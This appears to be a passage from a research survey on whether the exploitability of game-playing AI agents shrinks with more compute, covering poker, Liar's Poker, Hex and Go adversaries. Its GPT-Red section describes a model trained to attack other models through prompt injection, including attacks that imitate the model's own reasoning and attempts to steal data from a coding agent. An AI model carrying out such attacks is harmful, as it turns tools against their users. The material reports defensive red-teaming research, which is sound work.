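*Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) estimates how much a bidder could gain by deviating from a given set of bidding strategies. It divides the bidder's private information into ranges and, for each range, tests a grid of possible bids against sampled opponents. It then bounds how much a better bid between grid points, or an unlucky sample, could add to this estimate, which gives an upper limit on the gain that holds with high probability. Ranges that rarely come up have few samples, so their error bound can be as large as the whole payoff range.

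Each extra decision multiplies the work of checking a strategy. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) uses a related method to check learned strategies in a market where firms compete over several stages. The method builds a tree of everything one firm could see and do, with prices and observations rounded to a fixed number of levels. Because the tree grows exponentially with the number of stages, the researchers could go no further than four stages at 32 levels. Four stages already allow about a million price sequences, before counting what the firm observes, and a typical StarCraft game involves thousands of actions. The method also only estimates the best response, and the estimate becomes accurate only as the rounding gets finer, so it doesn't give a strict upper bound on exploitability.

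*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives a statistical bound on the average exploitability of a policy learned from data, in games that consist of a single payoff matrix that changes with the context. The bound depends on how quickly the payoff estimates improve with more data. It applies to a regularized form of exploitability, which measures distance from the equilibrium of a slightly altered game. Because the bound averages over contexts, the policy could still have serious weaknesses in a few of them. Games like poker and StarCraft also have far too many complete strategies to list in a matrix.

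### Why a league-trained network falls outside these methods

Zhang and Sandholm's simplest way to certify a known equilibrium is to expand every position that could arise when only one player changes strategy. A neural policy usually gives every legal action some probability, however small, and in that case the method has to expand the whole game. Zhang and Sandholm list as an open problem how to build the smallest tree that certifies a given strategy.

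One could leave the agent's rare actions unexplored. Suppose these actions have a total probability of 0.001 at each decision. After 100 decisions, there is about a 10% chance that the game has left the explored tree. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, this raises the limit on what an opponent can gain by up to 0.19, which might be tolerable. After 3,000 decisions, the chance is 95%, and the limit is worthless. Removing the rare actions from the agent would avoid this problem, but the certificate would still have to cover everything the opponent could do. It would also make the agent more predictable, which can be a weakness in games with hidden information.

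League training has no regret guarantee, because it doesn't keep regrets for each information set and its win rates cover only the opponents in the league. DeepStack's theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires a program that solves the game again at each decision and can list everything the opponent might be hiding, which is impossible in StarCraft.

Many agents, including AlphaStar's, also begin by imitating human games. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) proves that imitating even equilibrium play can leave an agent exploitable. In its counterexample, the data come from two players who follow an equilibrium and therefore never enter a certain state. A learner can copy the data exactly and still play badly in that state, which an opponent can enter on purpose. No amount of such data guarantees low exploitability unless there is a limit on how much more often a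 deviating player would visit a state than the players in the data do. A low error on recorded games therefore doesn't show how well an agent plays in the positions an exploiter would choose.

Recent work with exact guarantees is limited to games small enough for a computer to search completely. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) presents agents that adapt to an opponent's mistakes while checking how exploitable they are becoming. They check this by computing an exact best response over the full game tree.

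A similar gap appears in a proposal about AI systems that don't play games in the usual sense. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that a system is safe because it was trained in debate, where two models argue against each other. The argument needs training to have reached an approximate global equilibrium, and it divides this claim into three parts:

- An efficient pair of models exists that is close to a global equilibrium.
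- Training has converged to a local equilibrium, in which neither model can improve through small changes.
- The local equilibrium is close to a global one.

Researchers can test for local convergence by continuing to train and looking for improvement. Showing that the local equilibrium is close to a global one requires an upper bound on what any policy could gain, and none of the methods above can provide that bound for a large neural network. The agent in the secret-string game shows how far apart local and global equilibria can be. Unless its string is one digit away from the secret, changing any single digit doesn't help it in the first seat. In the second seat, it already wins every game against its own first-seat play, so it is at a local equilibrium with the maximum possible exploitability.

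## Does exploitability vanish with enough compute?

Nobody can prove that a large neural agent has low exploitability, so researchers watch how an exploiter's score changes as the agent trains longer. A falling score may mean that the agent is getting closer to perfect play, but it may also mean that the exploiter can no longer find the agent's weaknesses with the same compute budget.

### Two budgets and three curves

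An exploiter's score depends on two amounts of compute. The defender's budget, $D$, covers the tested agent's training and any search it does before each move. The exploiter's budget, $X$, covers the exploiter's training and search. $S(D,X)$ is the score of the best exploiter that a budget of $X$ produces against an agent with a budget of $D$. Like any exploiter's score, it is only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

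Researchers can vary the budgets in three ways.

| Curve | Defender's budget | Exploiter's budget | What the curve measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing defender | Rises | Fixed | Whether cheaply found weaknesses disappear |
| Growing exploiter | Fixed | Rises | An improving lower bound for one agent |
| Both growing | Rises | Rises in proportion | Whether stronger agents cost proportionally more to beat |

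Exploitability vanishes only if an exploiter's average winnings fall towards zero as the defender's training compute grows, however much compute the exploiter has. Plotting those winnings against the defender's compute tests this for only one amount of exploiter compute. Suppose an exploiter trained for one day wins 0.4 a game from an early agent and 0.1 from a later one. If an exploiter trained for 100 days would win 0.4 from both, the later agent's extra training has made the weakness harder to find without making it smaller.

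### What the theory promises

For solvers that store a separate strategy for every information set, exploitability provably goes to zero as the defender's compute grows. The upper bound on CFR's exploitability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of passes, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many passes. Plain CFR reached an exploitability of 0.0296 in Abrupt Dark Hex after 512 passes, and at that rate it would need about 51,000 to reach 0.003. This rate is the worst case, and solvers usually do better. Discounted CFR reached 0.001 in the same 512 passes, and Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em in 1,579.

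The proof assumes exact regrets for every action at every information set. A neural network trained on sampled games has only noisy estimates, with the fewest samples for situations that rarely arise in play. Because all situations share the network's parameters, an update that corrects the strategy in one can worsen it in another. More iterations alone don't remove these errors.

DeepStack's exploitability bound has one term that shrinks with the number of iterations and another that depends on the network's error. For example, if an agent's exploitability after $T$ iterations were $0.05 + 5/\sqrt T$, with the 0.05 coming from the network, more iterations could bring it close to 0.05 but no lower.

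| Iterations | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.055 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute removes 82% of the exploitability, and the second removes 45% of what is left. Exploitability never falls below 0.05, however many iterations are run. A better network would lower that floor, but the theorem doesn't specify how much compute is needed to train one.

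The guarantees for regularized self-play have the same gap. Holeček and Lisý prove that NashDreamer with R-NaD converges to an equilibrium if its learned model of the game is correct and no longer changing, and the R-NaD updates have no approximation or sampling error. They acknowledge that the practical algorithm only approximates each condition.

### Exploiter scores at three stages of training

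Holeček and Lisý trained exploiters for the same 3,000 updates at each of three stages of the agent's training, which shows how measured exploitability changes for each method as the agent trains longer. The scores below are lower bounds on NashConv, averaged over ten training runs.

| Game and training method | 10,000 updates | 20,000 updates | 30,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, R-NaD with learned model | 0.469 | 0.250 | 0.168 |
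| Goofspiel, MMD | 0.827 | 0.741 | 0.732 |
| Battleship, MMD with learned model | 1.209 | 0.969 | 0.817 |
| Battleship, R-NaD with learned model | 1.199 | 1.184 | 1.169 |

In Goofspiel, tripling the R-NaD agent's training cut its exploitability score by 64%. If that trend continued, cutting the score to a tenth would take about 12 times as much training. MMD's score in the same game fell by only 11%, and the same extrapolation gives about a billion times as much training. Three data points are too few for a forecast, but they show how much the answer depends on the method. The flattening of MMD's score fits the theory, because these agents trained with a constant entropy bonus, which moves the target away from the true equilibrium.

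How much an agent improves depends on the game as much as on the method. The R-NaD variant that improved so quickly in Goofspiel barely improved in Battleship. Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability exactly in the five larger games, so a weak exploiter couldn't distort the result, and every algorithm still seemed to be improving when training stopped.

### Solly, a Liar's Poker agent

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, measured a similar curve for Solly, an agent that plays a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Each of three players holds three hidden digits, each a 1, 2 or 3. Players take turns either raising the bid on how often some digit appears across all hands or challenging the current bid. Once everyone else has challenged, the bidder either accepts a count of the digits or makes one higher bid. A correct bid wins 1 unit from each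 opponent, and a wrong one loses 1 unit to each.

Solly learned by self-play with R-NaD. The researchers trained DQN exploiters against frozen checkpoints of Solly, with each exploiter facing two copies of the same checkpoint. They trained a separate exploiter for each seat for 1 million steps, using a network with three hidden layers of 64 units. Every 5,000 steps, the exploiter played 1,000 test rounds, and its score is the average of the last ten tests.

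In the three-player game, copies of Solly playing each other would average zero, so a positive score is a gain from deviating. Exploiters earned about 1.0 unit a round against a version trained for 10,000 steps, half of what a player would earn by winning every round with a bid. They still earned about 0.25 against much later versions, with no material difference between seats. In the two-player game, an exploiter won an average of 0.12 a hand from Solly over 1,000 hands (standard error 0.03).

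A weak exploiter can miss a weakness but can't create one. The levelling off at 0.25 therefore shows that Solly still had weaknesses worth at least about 0.25 a round after millions of steps, and that further self-play was no longer removing the ones this exploiter could find. The curve is much weaker evidence about any other weaknesses. Solly's full exploitability could have fallen to 0.25, or it could have stayed much higher while the exploiter found less of it.

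Dewey and colleagues made the exploiter's hidden layers four times as wide, and it did no better. They conclude that network size wasn't limiting the exploiter's performance. The learning algorithm could still have limited it, as could training for only 1 million steps, which is small next to the billions of hands that Solly trained on.

There is also evidence that part of the 0.25 comes from how the researchers trained Solly, rather than from the game itself. Exploiters did worse against a version that received its hand as a count of each digit instead of a list of digits, and against a version with a deeper network and larger rewards. Solly also drops any action with a probability below 3% and rounds the other probabilities to a grid of 32 values, which may make it slightly more exploitable. If the exploiters faced this rounded strategy, longer training wouldn't have removed the losses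 that the rounding caused.

With three players, even a perfect exploiter's score wouldn't be an upper bound on Solly's losses. In a preliminary test against two copies of OpenAI's language model o3, Solly lost 3 units per 100 rounds, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12. Dewey and colleagues suspect that the copies helped each other unintentionally, because both bid honestly and could read each other's bids.

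### Attacks that remove the agent's moves

Longer training doesn't always make an agent less exploitable. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an attacker that deletes some of the victim's legal moves before the victim chooses. The attacker learned which moves to delete, with the victim's losses as its reward. In Leduc poker, a tabular Q-learning agent earned 0.05 chips a hand with all its moves available. Here is how it did under the learned deletions.

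| When the deletions applied | Victim's average result (chips per hand) |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.05 |
| Only in testing | −0.58 |
| During further training and in testing | −2.65 |
| During training from scratch and in testing | −2.71 |

Kujur also trained NFSP victims on a five-rank version of Leduc. After the attacker had settled on its deletions, the victims trained for another 15,000 games, and their results fluctuated between −1.2 and −2.1 with no sign of recovery.

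Extra compute can't help the victim in the Kuhn poker experiment because the attacker's final choices fixed all of the victim's decisions. The victim, who acts first, had to check a jack (the worst card) and then call any bet, check a king (the best card) and then fold to a bet, and bet a queen. An opponent who bets after every check wins 2 chips from the jack and 1 from the king. Against the queen, the opponent calls with a king and folds a jack, winning 0.5 on average. Across the three cards, the victim loses an average of 1.17 chips a hand, compared with about 0.06 when both players follow an equilibrium. In the experiment, it lost 0.98.

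A legal opponent can't delete the victim's moves, because it chooses only its own. Exploitability compares strategies under fixed rules, but this attack changes the victim's rules and so creates a different game with a different value. The Leduc results therefore don't show that exploitability in ordinary Leduc stops falling. They also don't show that the victims learned badly, since Kujur didn't compute the best result possible with those moves deleted. Results may have got worse with training because the opponent was also learning and found out how to take advantage of the forced moves.

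The study is more relevant to agents whose tools or controls can fail. Kujur found that an attacker's deletions did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones in standard Leduc and 4.8 times as much in a version with 20 ranks, where the victim had 5,531 information sets. Training with random deletions reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.82 in one test, but a second defence based on random deletions didn't help. All of these games are tiny compared with those played by the agents in earlier sections.

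### Why playing strength scales more smoothly

Some of the clearest measurements of the effect of compute come from board games, but they measure strength rather than exploitability. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones gave the models Elo ratings, with zero set as the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

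Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of their games. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Search during play could replace training, and ten times as much training reduced the search needed by a factor of about 15.

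Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. An agent with training compute $C_i$ had an expected score against one with $C_j$ of

$$E_i=\frac{1}{1+(C_j/C_i)^{0.55}}$$

An agent with twice its opponent's compute had an expected score of about 59%, and one with ten times the compute had 78%. The trend held until the agents got close to perfect play, and the largest Connect Four agents came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such scaling laws let researchers pick the best network size for a given compute budget.

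These experiments don't test whether exploitability also reaches zero once an agent has enough compute. Jones points out that Elo assumes strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where Elo ratings are meaningless, and an exploiter breaks it too.

Matches against a perfect player don't measure exploitability in Hex or poker. In Hex, the first player wins with perfect play. When the perfect player moves second, all its moves lose against perfect replies, so perfect play gives no basis for choosing the move most likely to lead this particular agent into a mistake, as an exploiter would.

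A simple model from Jones illustrates the gap between strength and exploitability. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the time, as in Hex, and a player with a tenth of its opponent's compute should win about 9% of the time. The cyclic adversary took about a tenth as much compute to train as KataGo and won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

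Jones found no sudden jumps in strength as compute grew, but the cyclic adversary's breakthrough came abruptly, so it is risky to extrapolate the flat part of an exploiter's performance curve.

### GPT-Red and language models

A recent large experiment in which both budgets grow used language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other OpenAI models, mainly through prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to try to make the model follow them instead of its user's. The setting isn't a zero-sum game, because the defender also earns a reward for finishing its user's task, so exploitability in the strict sense doesn't apply. The closest equivalent is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which an attack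 works.

In each round of training, the attacker received a goal and one place in the defender's input that it could edit. It could test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. The defender then continued its task with the attack in place, and reinforcement learning updated both models. The researchers started GPT-Red from the company's GPT-5.5 model and trained it with about as much compute as they use in the reinforcement learning stage of a production model.

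In smaller experiments by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker's success rate against a given defender rose and fell repeatedly as the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on. The defender's resistance to attacks it had not trained on rose almost steadily. It rose faster and ended higher than that of defenders trained against attackers that didn't learn.

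Later saved versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against almost every saved version of the defender, so the two sides were not simply cycling through the same strategies. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers without updating the defender. These attackers did better against the defender they trained on and worse against others. This suggests that a defender's results against its self-play attacker understate how vulnerable it is to a dedicated exploiter.

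The production results track attack success as the defender grows. GPT-Red attacked a series of models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 in scenarios it had not trained on. Its success rate fell with each model, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The test therefore resembles a match between a Go program and the last adversary it trained against. In the nine-round Go experiment, the programs usually won such matches but lost to the next adversary. Nobody has reported training a new attacker of GPT-Red's size against a frozen GPT-5.6.

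Attacks from outside the training set gave mixed results:

- GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks, and the researchers kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole sets of tasks, including all the agentic coding tasks. Across these tests GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. Labelling errors account for some of the failures.
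- One family of attacks imitates the model's own reasoning so that the model mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own thoughts. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.
- None of the human-written attacks from a 2025 public contest worked on GPT-5.6, after the researchers corrected one grading error. The contestants had written them against other models, though, and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6.

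Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved" and that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try. GPT-Red could edit only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, so it couldn't attempt some attacks.

Another of their tests produced a growing-exploiter curve that is relevant to the doubt about Solly. GPT-Red and an untrained attacker, GPT-5.5, each tried to steal data from the same coding agent in ten new scenarios. They progressed at a similar pace on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks as it used more compute. Someone who saw only GPT-5.5's curve might have concluded that the agent had no further weaknesses.

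### The case for convergence

The argument that exploitability vanishes with enough compute can start with exact methods, which are guaranteed to drive it toward zero. Tabular solvers have confirmed this in practice in games up to the size of limit hold'em. Most measured exploitability curves for neural agents also fall with training. Even when more compute doesn't remove an exploit, it can make the agent harder to exploit, as extra search did for the Go agent that Timbers and colleagues tested.

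If this view is right, exploiters should need a growing share of the defender's compute to reach a given score. An exploiter with a fixed share should eventually do no better than a copy of the defender. Exploiting a remaining weakness should also win less each time, at least in games like poker, where losses vary in size.

### The case for a lasting attacker's advantage

An exploiter needs to find only one weakness in a fixed agent, while the defender has to play well in every situation an opponent can create. In Go, finding each new weakness took far more compute than repairing it, so a defender that wants to find weaknesses first has to spend most of that compute itself. Even with perfect best responses, the double oracle algorithm can take an exponential number of rounds.

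On this view, an exploiter trained from scratch against each new agent should keep winning using a small and roughly constant fraction of that agent's training compute, even as the agents' Elo ratings rise. Each round of defence should stop the previous exploiter but leave the agent vulnerable to a new one.

A small model shows how the attacker's advantage could last a long time and still end. Suppose an agent has 1,000 separate weaknesses, and random search takes 1 unit of compute to find the first. The defender finds and fixes them one by one, and the fixes take no compute. When $n$ weaknesses are left, finding one takes $1{,}000/n$ units on average.

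| Weaknesses left | Defender's total search cost | Exploiter's cost to find one | Exploiter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 690 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2,300 | 10 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 4,600 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 | 6,500 | 1,000 | 15% |

With enough compute, the defender's exploitability does fall to zero. But until more than 90% of the defender's weaknesses are gone, an exploiter needs less than 1% of the defender's compute to exploit it. If the exploiter can win every game using any single weakness, exploitability stays at its maximum until the defender fixes the last one.

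The answer depends on whether each fix removes exactly one weakness, as the model assumes. If a fix generalizes, the defender finishes much sooner. If it creates a new weakness, as when TStarBot-X learned to expect flying units behind every blocked entrance, the process may never end. The results in Go are discouraging, because the defenders had to learn variations of the ring attack almost one at a time. GPT-5.6 seems to have generalized better, but it still failed on a substantial share of the held-out attacks.

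Two of the Go attacks give a rough idea of how the compute needed for an attack changes as the defender's training compute grows. The vision transformer took an estimated 563 GPU-days to train, and the adversary that beat it needed 409 GPU-days of additional training. KataGo's May 2024 network took roughly 40,000 GPU-days to train, and the adversary that beat it needed 293 more. The comparison is loose because both adversaries were trained from earlier ones that already knew a cyclic attack, and the first won 78% of its games while the second won 56%. Still, KataGo's network used about 70 times as much training compute as the vision transformer, and attacking it took no more additional compute.
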